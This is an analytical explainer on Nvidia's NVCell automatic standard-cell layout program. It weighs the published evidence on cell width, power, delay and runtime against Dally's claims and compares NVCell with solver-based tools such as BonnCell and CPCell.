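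Only six of the 40 circuits were logic, and only one was for a 3nm process, so the averages are weak evidence of how the models would do on flip-flops at 2nm. Still, these models do far more than choose a net, without special training. They are also fairly cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $7.19 per private task, excluding computing and software licences. At that rate, 2,500 to 3,000 cells would cost about $18,000 to $22,000. But each task had a time limit of one to 12 hours, so a company would need to run many copies at once to finish a library overnight. Nobody has published a test of the 2026 models on TOPCELL's task, or of NVCell on this benchmark.

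### Does Nvidia use them for its own libraries?

Nvidia has not said that it uses a language model to lay out its production cells. In the 2026 conversation, as transcribed by PC Gamer, Dally discussed language models separately from NVCell, as assistants trained on Nvidia's internal documents. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* also discusses the two separately.

*Marco* (Ho, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents an Nvidia framework for building design assistants and repeats the results of the GPT-3.5 study. Its table marks DRC-Coder as running on the framework, but lists the cell layout assistant only as something the framework could support. Neither entry mentions use on a finished library.

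Dally's statement that the overnight run uses "one GPU" also makes it unlikely that the run includes some of these methods. GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, so Nvidia would have had to send each netlist outside the company. A model of TOPCELL's size would fit on one GPU, but the paper describes only experiments.

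## Are its cells as good as hand-designed ones?

According to PC Gamer's transcription, Dally said NVCell "matches or exceeds the human" on size, power and delay. Nvidia's researchers have published width comparisons for nearly 2,500 cells at 5nm and 3nm, which mostly support him on size. They have published only a few best-case figures for power and delay.

### How wide are the cells?

The fullest comparison, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers 1,078 single-row cells. It compares layouts from three versions of NVCell with the hand-designed library at 5nm.

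| Version | Clean layouts | Narrower than by hand | Same width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First NVCell | 91.2% | 11.8% | 77.6% | 1.8% |
| NVCell 2 | 98.8% | 13.7% | 80.1% | 4.3% |
| With transformer clustering | 100% | 14.5% | 83.3% | 2.2% |

The percentages are shares of the whole library, so a cell that a version failed to finish appears in none of the last three columns. (NVCell 2's shares also leave out seven or eight cells that it did finish.)

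The latest version made 156 cells narrower than the engineers had, 898 the same width and 24 wider. In width, "matches or exceeds" therefore fairly describes about 98% of the cells. Dally's stronger phrase, "better than the human designs", fits only about one in seven.

Many of the ties were probably unavoidable. The two-column NAND is already as narrow as possible, and any competent engineer or program will find the minimum width for most small gates. Large cells are a better test because they have many more possible placements.

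The earlier papers give slightly different figures. In 2021, Ren and colleagues reported clean layouts for over 92% of the cells. Of the finished cells, 15% were narrower than the hand-designed versions and less than 2% were wider. The 2024 table implies that about 13% of the first version's finished cells were narrower, which is about 20 fewer cells than the 2021 figure. The library or the program may have changed between the two papers. For NVCell 2, Ho and colleagues reported 98.9% clean and 13.9% narrower in 2023. These figures differ from the 2024 table by one cell and two cells, respectively.

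The share of narrower cells rises with each version, which suggests that the program kept getting better at saving width. But the library includes the 94 hard cells that the first version could not finish, and these account for nearly all the improvement. Converting the percentages into numbers of cells and subtracting the hard ones gives:

| Version | Hard cells narrower | Hard cells wider | Other cells narrower | Other cells wider |
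|---|---|---|---|---|
| First NVCell | 0 | 0 | 127 | 19 |
| NVCell 2 | 21 | 26 | 127 | 20 |
| With transformer clustering | 28 | 11 | 128 | 13 |

Among the other 984 cells, the number of narrower layouts hardly changed in three years, probably because the first version had already saved most of the width its method could save there. Later versions could wire more cells, and some of the additional layouts were narrower than the engineers' layouts.

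### What does "14.5% smaller" mean?

The abstract of the 2024 paper is misleading on this point. Ho and colleagues write there that their method achieves "14.5% smaller cell width than an industrial standard cell library", which readers will naturally take to mean that the cells are 14.5% narrower on average. Later in the paper, they write that the layouts are smaller for "14.5% of over 1000 cells", and their table agrees with this second version.

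The first reading cannot be right. If only 14.5% of the cells shrank, they would have to shrink to zero width for the average reduction per cell to reach 14.5%. If each of them became 10% narrower, the average reduction would be 1.45%, and the 24 wider cells would lower it further. Ho and colleagues give no average for the whole library.

For the 94 hard cells, the hand-designed versions average 33.90 columns. In 2023, NVCell 2 averaged 34.97, about 3% more, but it produced clean layouts for only 82 of the cells, so the averages may not cover the same cells. The latest NVCell versions, from a year later, average 33.60 columns, less than 1% below the hand-designed average.

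A difference of 0.30 columns per cell is a net saving of about 28 columns over the 94 cells. The 11 wider layouts must have added at least 11 columns, so the 28 narrower ones saved at least 39 in total, or about 1.4 columns each. That is a useful but modest saving in a cell of 30 or 40 columns.

The researchers also published widths for individual cells:

| Cell | By hand | NVCell | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
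| Latch | 26 | 26 | None |
| Combinational cell | 27 | 26 | 3.7% |
| Combinational cell for clock signals | 28 | 27 | 3.6% |
| Flip-flop | 39 | 38 | 2.6% |
| Latch with about 100 transistors | 58 | 56 | 3.4% |
| Another flip-flop | 42 | 33 | 21.4% |

The large latch comes from the clustering version and the other five from NVCell 2. The last flip-flop, which Ho and colleagues showed in their 2023 slides, is an outlier because it saves nine columns, while Ren and colleagues had found savings of one to eight with the first version. Experienced engineers would be unlikely to waste nine of 42 columns if they were trying to make the cell as narrow as possible, so they may have had another aim.

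### Do the results hold on newer processes?

At 3nm, Ho and colleagues compared two sets of cells with hand-designed versions, using the clustering network that they had trained at 5nm:

| Cell architecture | Cells | Narrower | Same width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five routing tracks | 938 | 11.4% | 81.7% | 4.4% |
| Four routing tracks | 458 | 7.2% | 92.4% | 0.4% |

The results resemble those at 5nm, though fewer cells in both sets are narrower than the hand-designed versions. Only two cells in the four-track set are wider, but that set is less than half the size of the other and may contain simpler circuits. These results are good evidence that NVCell's performance at 5nm didn't depend on tuning it to one library.

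Nvidia has published no comparison with hand design at 2nm. In *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*, Ho and Ren compare their 2nm cells only with those from earlier automatic methods. GPT-3.5's clusters made several of the layouts narrower, so NVCell had missed the minimum width for those cells. Skilled engineers might have found the same or greater savings.

### What is the evidence on power and delay?

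Ho and colleagues characterised the power and delay of eight flip-flops from the clustering version and compared each with its hand-designed layout. Performance improved by up to 7%, power by up to 8% and area by up to 4%. They give no averages and no results for individual cells.

"Up to" describes only the best cell on each measure. Suppose one of the eight flip-flops used 8% less power, three used the same amount and four used 3% more. The researchers could still report an improvement of up to 8%, even though the eight would use 0.5% more power on average. The best results for power, performance and area may also come from three different cells.

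In the slides for the same paper, Ho and colleagues list larger improvements, of up to 12% in power, 8% in delay and 14.29% in area, but don't give the number of cells. A cell that shrinks from 28 columns to 24, for example, saves 14.29% of its area. This saving is more than three times the best among the paper's eight flip-flops, so the slides probably include other cells or newer layouts.

Improvements of a few per cent are plausible. If both layouts follow the same netlist with the same transistor sizes, they can differ only in their parasitics (stray resistance and capacitance), so a better layout cannot speed up the transistors themselves. Parasitics added about 10% to one delay in Vangala's five-input NAND, so removing them entirely would have shortened that delay by only about 9%. They probably matter more in a 5nm flip-flop, which has longer and finer wires.

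The published versions of NVCell don't optimise power or delay directly. The placer's score includes cell width and total wire length, and shorter wires usually have less capacitance. But the total can fall while the wire that determines the cell's delay gets longer. Ho and colleagues list optimising layouts for power, performance and area as future work.

The average total wire length for the hard cells fell from 436.67 with NVCell 2 to 422.37 with the clustering version, but even here the researchers give no figure for the engineers' layouts. Dally's statement about power and delay could well be true of the whole library, but the published evidence shows only that some flip-flops improved.

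### How good were the hand-designed cells?

A cell that is narrower than its hand-designed counterpart is impressive only if the engineer was trying to minimize width. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of the industrial library did not aim for minimum width in every cell. They still found what they call "meaningful size reduction" in some important arithmetic cells and flip-flops.

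An engineer may have good reasons to leave a cell wide. Vangala, for example, left a flip-flop wide to keep its stored bit away from its clock wires. Nvidia's researchers don't report how many of their 156 narrower cells lost a benefit like this.

It is also unclear whose engineers drew the library. The papers call it only "industrial", but Ho and colleagues describe the hard cells as "from tsmc5" in their 2023 slides. This presumably refers to the 5nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. The cells could come from TSMC's own library or from one that Nvidia drew for that process. If TSMC drew them, the published comparisons don't include work by the eight-person team Dally mentioned.

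The comparison also leaves out multi-row cells, which the published versions could not lay out. The 1,078 cells are 36% to 43% of the 2,500 to 3,000 that Dally cited, although he may have counted cells differently. Nvidia has not published results for the rest.

The percentages also give every cell equal weight, while a chip may use one cell millions of times and another hardly at all. Suppose NVCell makes a group of cells 5% narrower. If those cells fill 40% of a block (a section of a chip), they save 2% of the block's area. If they fill 2%, they save only 0.1%. To work out how much area Nvidia saves, one would need to know how often its chips use each narrower cell.

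### Can narrower cells make a chip harder to wire?

A narrower cell can make the chip larger overall if wires can't reach the cell's pins. To connect a pin, the routing software runs a wire over the cell and places a via on the pin. Each via and wire end needs space around it, so connecting one pin may block the best spot on the next. A narrower cell has the same number of pins but fewer vertical tracks crossing it, so the software has fewer ways to connect them all.

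*Standard Cell Library Evaluation with Multiple lithography-compliant verification* (Li, Ang and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem at GlobalFoundries, another foundry. Cells had shrunk from 12 tracks high at 65nm to 7.5 at 14nm, and routing software was having trouble reaching the pins. Chip designers then have to spread the cells out, which makes the chip larger. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which the smallest cells did not necessarily produce the smallest chip.

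Li and colleagues' own test places every cell beside every other cell in each possible orientation, has routing software connect the pins, and lists the design rule violations. A library of 1,000 cells requires about 2.5 million placed copies. In five libraries, they found between 11 and 28 cells with violations, compared with at most six using the test that the software's maker recommended. The violations appear only when wires connect to the cells, so a layout that passes DRC by itself can still cause them.

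Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on a block. They used their own layout program to make three versions of a 40-cell library for an invented 3nm process. They then built the same image-compression circuit, with tens of thousands of cells, from each version:

| | No requirement for pins | Pins spread over different rows | Spread out, with at least four access points each |
|---|---|---|---|
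| Average cell width (columns) | 6.43 | 6.43 | 6.45 |
| Violations in the block | 277 | 11 | 0 |
| Block area (µm²) | 2,282 | 2,282 | 2,320 |
| Power (mW) | 28.7 | 30.0 | 30.1 |

The first two versions have the same average width, but one produced 25 times as many violations as the other. Between the first and third versions, the clock pin in one flip-flop went from two possible connection points to seven, with no change in the cell's width. Removing the last 11 violations required adding one column to a single cell, an XOR gate, and the block grew by 1.7%.

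This matters for the 83.3% of NVCell's cells that tied with the engineers' versions, because two clean layouts of equal width can differ greatly in how easily a chip designer can use them. Either version could be better. NVCell 2's router puts a cell's pins wherever they suit the wiring inside the cell, within the permitted positions. The program's "pin density" measures crowding around the transistors' terminals, not how easily wires can reach the finished cell's pins. Nvidia's engineers may restrict the permitted positions to leave room for outside wires, but Ho and colleagues report no test of this.

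Narrower cells can also shrink a block by a larger percentage than the average reduction in cell width. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues allowed cuts in the gate strips, so that the two transistors in a column could take different signals. The average cell became 3.0% narrower, while the block became 6.5% smaller. The savings were concentrated in multiplexers (cells that select one of several inputs), latches and flip-flops, which the block presumably used heavily. Most of Nvidia's 94 hard cells are flip-flops, so an average width saving of under 1% could reduce a chip's area by a larger percentage.

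A third result shows that average width can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues added second layouts of their cells, with the wires shifted sideways to line up with the chip's wiring grid. The second layouts averaged 6.56 columns wide, compared with 6.08 for the originals. Yet at a target clock period of 0.2 nanoseconds, adding them made the block about 9% smaller, because the placement software could switch to a version that fitted instead of moving the cell.

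These results come from one circuit, an invented manufacturing process and a different layout program, so the percentages don't apply to Nvidia's chips. But they do show that a library's average cell width is a poor predictor of block area. Nobody has published a comparison of the same block or chip built with NVCell's cells and with hand-designed ones.

### What could Dally's newer results add?

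Dally was probably describing a later version of NVCell than the one in the 2024 paper, and Nvidia may have much better evidence than it has published. Its engineers must have power and delay figures for every cell they use in a chip, and they would also know how easily the chip's wires reach the pins. If Nvidia builds its GPUs from these cells, it has evidently judged them good enough. That is some evidence that they are good, because a poor library would cost Nvidia a lot of money.

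But Dally gave no numbers for any of his three measures and did not say which human designs he meant. Nvidia may not have any for a new process, since it has little reason to pay eight people to draw cells by hand for ten months if NVCell now ports the library overnight. He may have meant hand-designed cells from an older process, a sample that engineers drew for comparison, or the foundry's own library. The foundry's library would allow the most useful test, because Nvidia could build the same part of a GPU from each library and compare the area, power and speed.

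## Can a whole library be done overnight on one GPU?

Nvidia has been giving figures for the time NVCell saves since December 2021, and the claimed savings have grown. In a blog post from the week of that year's Design Automation Conference, the company wrote that the program cut months of work for a ten-person team to "a couple days". According to PC Gamer, Dally said at Nvidia's GTC conference in spring 2022 that a port used to take about ten people "the better part of a year" and now took "a couple of GPUs running for a few days". *Nvidia R&D chief on how AI is improving chip design*, a forum post, links to a report of the talk dated 18 April 2022, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Is Making Next-Gen GPUs ‘Better Than Human’ Thanks To AI* appeared three days later.

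| Date | By hand | With NVCell | Left for engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Ten people, months | A couple of days, hardware not given | A few difficult cells |
| Spring 2022 | About ten people, most of a year | A couple of GPUs, a few days | 8% of the cells |
| March 2026 | Eight people, about ten months | One GPU, one night | Not given |

The estimate for manual work has stayed roughly the same, since ten people working for eight months also comes to 80 person-months. If "a few days" on two GPUs means three, computing time has fallen from 144 GPU-hours to about 12.

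The work left for engineers matters more. In 2022, they still had to lay out 8% of the cells. At the average rate for manual work, that is 6.4 person-months, or more than three weeks for a team of eight. But most of the leftover cells were flip-flops and latches, which are harder than average. If the leftover cells took three times as long, the team would have needed about two and a half months. The 92% figure for finished cells also seems to come from the 2021 paper, where it covers only single-row cells, so engineers would have had to lay out the multi-row cells too.

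A port in 2022 therefore still took weeks or months, even though the automatic part took days. By 2024, NVCell could finish every single-row cell in its 5nm test library. That probably saved more time than cutting the computer run from a few days to one night.

### How much time does each cell get?

A 12-hour night has 43,200 seconds. If the program lays out one cell at a time, that allows about 14 seconds per cell for a library of 3,000 cells and 17 seconds for 2,500. If only 625 to 750 of the cells have distinct layouts, each layout can take about a minute.

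The 2021 program was fast enough for simple cells but far too slow for large ones. Ren and colleagues reported that most cells took between a few seconds and a few minutes, while the largest took a couple of hours. It ran up to 20 threads (instruction streams that run at the same time) on a server with Intel Xeon processors. The only GPU Ren and colleagues mention is the V100 they used to train the networks.

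A few slow cells can take up most of the time. Suppose 90% of a 3,000-cell library takes one minute per cell and the other 10% takes an hour per cell. The fast cells need 45 hours and the slow ones 300, which is 345 hours in total, or about two weeks. To finish in 12 hours, the program would have to work on 29 cells at once. At 20 threads per cell, it would need 580 threads, which a few large servers could supply.

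Cells are easy to lay out in parallel because no cell's layout depends on another's. With enough processors, the whole run takes only as long as its slowest cell, which in 2021 took a couple of hours. Nvidia could have run the 2021 program on a whole library overnight, although it would have failed on some cells. The surprising part of Dally's statement is that the run needs only one GPU.

### Were the later versions faster?

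NVCell 2 was slower. Ho and colleagues wrote that its routability network took about half a second to evaluate a placement, more than 1,000 times faster than routing it. Routing must have taken more than eight minutes per placement, then. At half a second each, 86,400 evaluations fit in a 12-hour night, or about 29 per cell for a library of 3,000 cells. Annealing needs far more than that because the program ran the network after every change.

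On average, the network made placement 4.33 times slower. If the changes ran one after another, each took about 0.15 seconds without the network and 0.65 seconds with it. Even 0.15 seconds is a long time for a computer to move a few transistors and update a score, so the code could probably have been made much faster.

Ho and colleagues found that the 2024 version, which uses clusters instead of this network, was 12.7 times faster than NVCell 2 on average for the hard cells with more than 80 transistors. They give no speedup for smaller cells, which make up most of a library.

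If a large cell takes an hour to place without either network, and both averages apply to it, NVCell 2 would take about four hours and 20 minutes and the clustering version about 20 minutes. Even 20 minutes is about 70 times the 17 seconds available.

Both versions also place and route each cell repeatedly to find good weights for the placement score. Ho and colleagues say the time depends on the number of samples, iterations and workers (copies of the program running in parallel), but they don't give a total. If a hard cell needed 20 trials with 500 seconds of routing each, it would take nearly three hours, and all 94 hard cells, done one at a time, would take about 11 days.

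In June 2024, NVCell was still too slow for GPT-3.5 to run it after every change to the clusters, according to *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*.

Other groups' programs also take far longer on large cells than on small ones. Hougardy and colleagues report 6 seconds for NAND and NOR gates in an invented 3nm process, 5,251 seconds for flip-flops with scan inputs, and 11 hours for a clock buffer with 141 transistors. Cheng and colleagues' program took 254 seconds on one flip-flop and 15,773 seconds, or more than four hours, on a cell that combines two. Both programs spend part of their time proving that their layouts are optimal or nearly so, which NVCell doesn't attempt.

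Hougardy and colleagues also report that a whole library of 261 cells in Samsung's 2nm process took 15 hours, one of the few such times published. At that rate, 2,500 to 3,000 cells would take six to seven days. The library included 19 large clock buffers, so the group almost certainly ran many cells at once. An overnight port is therefore believable, but the published programs would need many processors to do it.

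### What could have changed since 2024?

Nvidia's papers give no running time for a whole library, and the company hasn't explained how the work now fits on one GPU. Several changes could have contributed.

One way to shorten the running time is to use faster code. The first three versions of NVCell used Python, and their design rule checker used Perl, which are convenient languages for research but slow for this kind of calculation. In 2021, Ren and colleagues expected that rewriting both programs in C++ would reduce the running time significantly, but the 2024 version still used Python and Perl.

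Nvidia could also have moved the placement or routing to the GPU. A single annealing run suits a GPU poorly because each change depends on the one before. But a GPU can do thousands of similar calculations at once, so it could anneal many cells, or many copies of one cell, in parallel. Nvidia and the University of Texas at Austin developed DREAMPlace for the related problem of placing cells on a chip. Nvidia says it cut the time to place a block of ten million cells from nearly four hours to as little as five minutes, a 43-fold speedup. The same speedup would reduce the hypothetical 345-hour library to eight hours, but NVCell solves a different problem and may not gain as much.

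A third possibility is that Nvidia now uses the reinforcement learning placer, which takes seconds per cell. It may have improved since the 2021 paper, where it matched simulated annealing (SA) on at most 91% of the test cells. Dally's 2023 slides describe it as "as good as SA on 97% cells". At five seconds per cell, placing 3,000 cells would take about four hours and leave eight hours for the wiring. This is a guess, but it would fit Dally's description of NVCell as a program based on reinforcement learning.

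Dally may also have been speaking loosely about the hardware. In 2022 he said the job took "a couple of GPUs", only a few months after Ren and colleagues described a program that ran mainly on Xeon processors. By "one GPU" he may mean a server with one GPU and many ordinary processor cores. If so, most of the computation may run on those cores, and the program may have changed less than his statement suggests.

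### What work comes before and after the run?

Before NVCell can start, someone has to give its checker the rules of the new process, which takes several weeks by hand and perhaps much less with a language model. Hougardy and colleagues report that adapting their own program to a new industrial process used to take months and now takes a few weeks. For the simpler rules of a public 3nm design kit, they needed only a few hours.

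The networks may need training too. Retraining the 2021 routability predictor for a new process would mean routing about 18,000 placements, which could easily take longer than a night. However, Ho and colleagues used the clustering network at 3nm without retraining it.

Even the final rule check could be too slow for one machine. Chang and colleagues found that a commercial checker took 215 seconds on one cell. At that rate, checking 3,000 cells one at a time would take seven and a half days, so a company would have to check 15 at once to finish in 12 hours. Checking many cells in one job would probably save some of this time. Dally didn't say whether the overnight run includes this check.

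Characterisation comes later and can take days of computing. Engineers also have to review the results, and some cells may need changes that NVCell cannot make because its netlist is fixed. In the Samsung library, the chip's designers used the automatic layouts of logic cells and latches without manual work, but the clock buffers still needed new transistor sizes to meet their timing targets.

A library may also need more than one run. Nvidia's 2nm library seems to have grown gradually, since Ho and Ren had only 124 clean layouts to train on in June 2024. A fast program is still very useful, because engineers can rerun it whenever the rules or the cell architecture change.

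### Does the saving include the cost of building NVCell?

Dally compares 80 person-months of layout with one night of computing, but leaves out the years Nvidia's researchers spent developing NVCell. Ren and colleagues published the first description in December 2020, so the work had been going on for more than five years when Dally spoke. The 2021 paper has three authors, the 2023 paper eight and the 2024 paper seven. Nvidia hasn't said how much time they spent on NVCell.

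If four people (an invented team size) worked full-time on the program for five years, it took 240 person-months, as much as three ports by hand. Dally's 2023 slides list four processes for Nvidia's main GPUs over about ten years: 28nm, 16nm, 7nm and 5nm. That makes three changes, so with one port per change, the program would take about a decade to save as much labor as went into it.

The usual reply, and a good one, is that Nvidia pays for the program once and uses it at every process change. The program may recover its cost sooner than the example suggests, because a single process can need several libraries, such as the five-track and four-track sets of cells at 3nm. Updating the rule checker adds work each time, but several weeks for a few engineers is much less than 80 person-months. Manual porting also depends on earlier investment, since the engineers need years of experience and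 their own scripts.

Nvidia has already paid to develop NVCell, so for its next port it only has to compare the cost of running and updating the program with the cost of a layout team. A company considering writing its own program would also have to include the cost of years of development, which it would need several ports to recover.

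## How do other automatic layout tools compare?

Researchers have been automating cell layout for more than 40 years, mostly without reinforcement learning. *Standard Cell Library Design and Optimization Methodology for ASAP7 PDK* (2018) cites papers on optimal cell layout from 1979 and 1987. An early approach treated diffusion sharing as the puzzle of drawing a figure without lifting the pen, where each net is a point and each transistor is a line between the nets at its source and drain. If one stroke covers every line once (an "Eulerian trail"), the order of the lines gives a row in which all neighbouring transistors share diffusion.

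Only the two ends of a stroke can be at points with an odd number of lines. So if a row has more than two nets that appear an odd number of times at its sources and drains, it must have breaks:

breaks ≥ (number of odd nets / 2) − 1

In the NMOS row of the NAND, Y and GND appear once each and X appears twice. That makes two odd nets, so the row needs no break. A row of four transistors with six odd nets needs at least two breaks, and if each takes one column, the row can't be narrower than six columns. Hougardy and colleagues still use bounds of this kind in BonnCell, the layout program from the University of Bonn, to reject hopeless placements early.

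BonnCell was in use long before NVCell existed. In *BonnCell* (2013), Hougardy, Nieberg and Schneider reported that the first layout of a new memory circuit had taken a month and a half instead of the expected minimum of three months. In *Automatic Cell Layout in the 7nm Era* (2017), Cremer, Hougardy and colleagues wrote that a leading chip manufacturer was using their algorithms to design 7nm cells, but conceded that experienced designers had so far produced better layouts than programs. In *Cohesive Techniques for Cell Layout Optimization Supporting 2D Metal-1 Routing Completion* (2018), Jo, Ahn and colleagues still described standard cell layout in industry as manual, so BonnCell was probably an exception.

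### Layout as a list of conditions

The main alternative to NVCell's approach is to write the whole layout problem, both placement and routing, as conditions for a solver to satisfy. If the solver finishes, it also proves that no better layout exists. *SP&R* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of this kind from the University of California San Diego. Chia-Tung Ho, who co-wrote the paper, later led the work on NVCell 2.

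Take two transistors in the same row, with left edges at x₁ and x₂ and widths w₁ and w₂. If the first is on the left, the solver has two choices:

- x₂ = x₁ + w₁, if the regions that face each other are on the same net and can merge
- x₂ ≥ x₁ + w₁ + d, where d is the smallest gap that the process allows

Two more conditions cover the opposite order. Each row of the NAND has only one pair of transistors, but a row of 18 transistors has 153.

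Wires become flows. For each connection, the solver sends one unit from one terminal to the other across a grid, and at every grid point it must satisfy

units out − units in = 1 at the start, −1 at the end, and 0 everywhere else

The layout has a piece of wire wherever a unit flows, and the design rules also restrict which pieces can be near each other. In SP&R, the start and end points depend on where the transistors are placed, so the solver chooses the placement and the wiring together.

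NVCell has to finish a placement before its router can test whether the cell can be wired, which is why its developers needed so many ways of estimating routability. Solving both steps together can also use less metal. *Logical Reasoning Techniques for Physical Layout in Deep Nanometer Technologies* (Park, 2021) reports that, for a half adder, a cell that adds two bits, this reduced metal use from 241 units to 230 compared with placing first and routing afterwards. It also reduced the number of tracks used on M2, the layer above M1, from two to one, which is useful because the wires between cells also need that layer.

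SP&R minimises cell width first, then the number of M2 tracks, then the length of metal. Lee and colleagues used it to make a whole library for ASAP7, the public 7nm design kit. Their largest cells had up to 36 transistors and took up to 1.75 hours each. On average, the layouts were 0.1 columns narrower than the known ones and used 0.3 fewer M2 tracks. The savings were so small that the existing layouts must already have been close to the minimum width. This fits Nvidia's results, in which most of NVCell's cells tied with the engineers' versions.

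However, the proof does not cover every cell in the library. To finish the larger cells, Lee and colleagues divided them into parts and limited where some wires could go, and either step can exclude the best layout.

### BonnCell: from 15 transistors to 160

The 2017 version of BonnCell separates placement from routing, as NVCell does, but searches the placements exhaustively. It begins with the smallest width that could hold the transistors and abandons a partial arrangement as soon as a bound shows that it can't fit. If nothing fits, it adds a column and starts again. Among the narrowest placements, it picks the one with the shortest connections between gates, and an integer programming solver then routes all the nets at once. Cremer and colleagues report that cells with up to 15 transistors typically took a few minutes.

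That version could prove that a placement was as narrow as possible, but not that it could be wired. Cremer and colleagues used the length of the gate connections as a guide to whether a placement could be wired, but acknowledged that this was not a guarantee.

The newest version closes this gap by checking routability during the placement search. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver determines whether each complete placement can be legally wired. A single search may need more than ten million of these full checks, so the solver saves time by reusing conflicts found in one placement when it checks the next, which is often similar. Hougardy and colleagues report that the program takes 60 seconds to lay out a 28-transistor flip-flop across two rows and prove that no other placement of the same width has a shorter estimated wire length.

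SAT solvers are fast partly because they stop at the first legal answer, which may be a poor one. In Park's example of wiring outside cells, a SAT solver took only 0.02% as long as integer programming. But its wiring scored 416, where lower is better and the best possible score was 212. BonnCell therefore uses SAT to check whether a wiring exists, then shortens the wires by applying integer programming to small parts of the cell.

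Hougardy and colleagues tested the program on 52 layouts for NS3K, an invented 3nm process, and compared the widths with those that the process's developers had reported:

| Cells | Earlier average width (columns) | BonnCell's average width (columns) |
|---|---|---|
| NAND and NOR gates | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| AND and OR gates | 7.43 | 6.43 |
| Multiplexers | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| Half adder | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| Scan flip-flops | 15.00 | 12.00 |
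| All 52 layouts | 8.96 | 8.31 |

The average saving is 7%, and all 52 widths are provably the smallest possible for these netlists and rules. But the earlier layouts may have been easy to improve on. On 38 cells that another group's 2026 program also laid out, BonnCell averaged 8.39 columns and the other program averaged 8.47, a difference of about 1%.

Hougardy and colleagues acknowledge that the rules of the invented process are also too lenient. They made a stricter version that they consider closer to real 2nm processes, and nine of the 52 layouts then needed an extra column.

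BonnCell doesn't prove that its layouts are optimal for its largest cells. It divides clock buffers, some with more than 200 transistors, into blocks, plans where the blocks go and then lays out one part at a time. In the Samsung 2nm library that took 15 hours, the largest cell had 160 transistors. Hougardy and colleagues describe the clock buffers as comparable in quality to what experienced designers produce in several weeks, but give no measurements to support this. They also write that a company is using the program's cells in a high-end 2nm processor. They don't name the company, though one of them works at IBM.

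### CPCell and SO3-Cell

The San Diego group has since replaced SP&R with faster programs. The newest is CPCell, with which Cheng and colleagues made the libraries for their experiments on pin access. Its solver can prove a layout optimal, but the time this takes rises steeply with the size of the cell. They used an invented 3nm process and stopped any run after 150,000 seconds, or nearly 42 hours:

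| Cell | Transistors | Time without shortcuts (s) | Best time with shortcuts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 24 | 254 | 106 |
| Flip-flop with reset | 28 | 11,251 | 6,512 |
| Stronger flip-flop | 32 | 9,211 | 1,017 |
| Strongest flip-flop | 34 | 133,523 | 70,156 |
| Two flip-flops in one cell | 44 | Unfinished | 15,773 |
| Large buffer | 48 | Unfinished | 533 |

Without shortcuts, going from 24 to 34 transistors multiplied the time by more than 500. The time depends on more than the number of transistors, since the buffer is the largest cell but has only five nets and many identical transistors.

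CPCell has three main shortcuts. It can fix the order of identical transistors, which loses nothing because swapping them gives the same layout. It can stop once its score is within 0.5% or 1% of the theoretical limit. It can also group transistors into clusters and require each cluster to form an unbroken chain. Unlike NVCell's placer, CPCell can't split a bad cluster. For the 28-transistor flip-flop, clusters of up to four transistors left no possible layout.

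The layout run for the 44-transistor cell finished only with both clustering and early stopping. Cheng and colleagues say early stopping still guarantees the smallest width, but they accept that clustering can exclude the best layout, so the cell's width of 25 columns is not proved to be the minimum.

Even so, solvers have become much faster. Cheng and colleagues ran four programs on the same computer to lay out the 24-transistor flip-flop:

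| Program | Width (columns) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| PROBE3.0 | 18 | 17,010 |
| SMTCell-GR | 18 | 9,075 |
| SO3-Cell | 14 | 262 |
| CPCell | 14 | 106 |

The time fell from almost five hours to less than two minutes. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the programs support different rules and SO3-Cell used twice as many parallel workers as CPCell. Some of the width saving comes from CPCell's ability to cut a gate strip in two, so that part may be due more to the choice of cell architecture than to a better search.

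Each proof described so far applies to only one netlist, although an equivalent netlist might allow a narrower cell. *SO3-Cell* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit by using mixed-integer linear programming to choose the netlist's transistor arrangement, the placement and the routing together. This gives the solver far more to search. *TOPCELL* saved time by leaving the choice of arrangement to a language model.

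In the comparison with CPCell, SO3-Cell considered only a restricted set of arrangements to save time, so the 262 seconds covers only part of its full search. On the 28-transistor flip-flop, it matched CPCell's width of 17 columns but reached the time limit before finishing its proof. It produced no layout for the 44-transistor cell.

### Is a proof worth the time?

A solver can spend most of its time proving that a layout is the best after finding it. In one CPCell run on the 24-transistor flip-flop, without the extra objectives that speed up the solver, it found the best layout within 672 seconds. It then spent another 13,062 seconds, about 95% of the run, proving that no better layout existed. A company could have stopped after about 11 minutes with the same layout, but it would not have known that the layout was the best.

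This uncertainty affects the many NVCell cells that tied with the engineers' versions. NVCell can't show whether such a cell has the minimum width or whether both the tool and the engineers missed a narrower layout. A solver could show this for the small and medium-sized cells.

Here is how the published programs compare on their largest cells:

| Program | Process | Largest cell (transistors) | Time | Proof of smallest width |
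|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP&R | Public 7nm kit | 36 | Up to 1.75 hours | Only without the shortcuts for large cells |
| BonnCell | Samsung 2nm | 160 | 15 hours for the library | Not for the largest cells |
| CPCell | Invented 3nm | 48 | 9 minutes | Yes, for this cell |
| SO3-Cell, in CPCell's test | Invented 3nm | 28 | Over 41 hours | Unfinished |
| NVCell, 2024 version | Industrial 5nm | 114 | Not published | None |

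NVCell handles larger cells than the San Diego programs, and BonnCell handles even larger ones. Both manage these cells by giving up proof that the layout is optimal. Beyond about 50 transistors, the difficulty is therefore mainly in that proof, and a company can use a solver for large cells if it accepts layouts that may not be the best.

In *Standard Cell Layout Generation*, a review of the field, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe the same choice between dividing a cell into parts, which is fast but can miss the best solution, and searching exhaustively, which finds it slowly. They classify cell layout as NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast on every case as the cells grow. Exact methods are still practical up to a point because cells are small. They expect further gains from changing the netlist and from fusing several cells into one, which reduces the number of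 pins that outside wires have to reach.

Nvidia's other argument against solvers concerned the design rules. In their 2020 paper, Ren and colleagues objected that SAT routers often fail on complicated cells because they choose from routes prepared in advance. They accepted that mixed-integer programming could route very complex cells at 7nm. Their objection was fair for the SAT routers they had in mind, but it doesn't apply to BonnCell, which considers every legal route.

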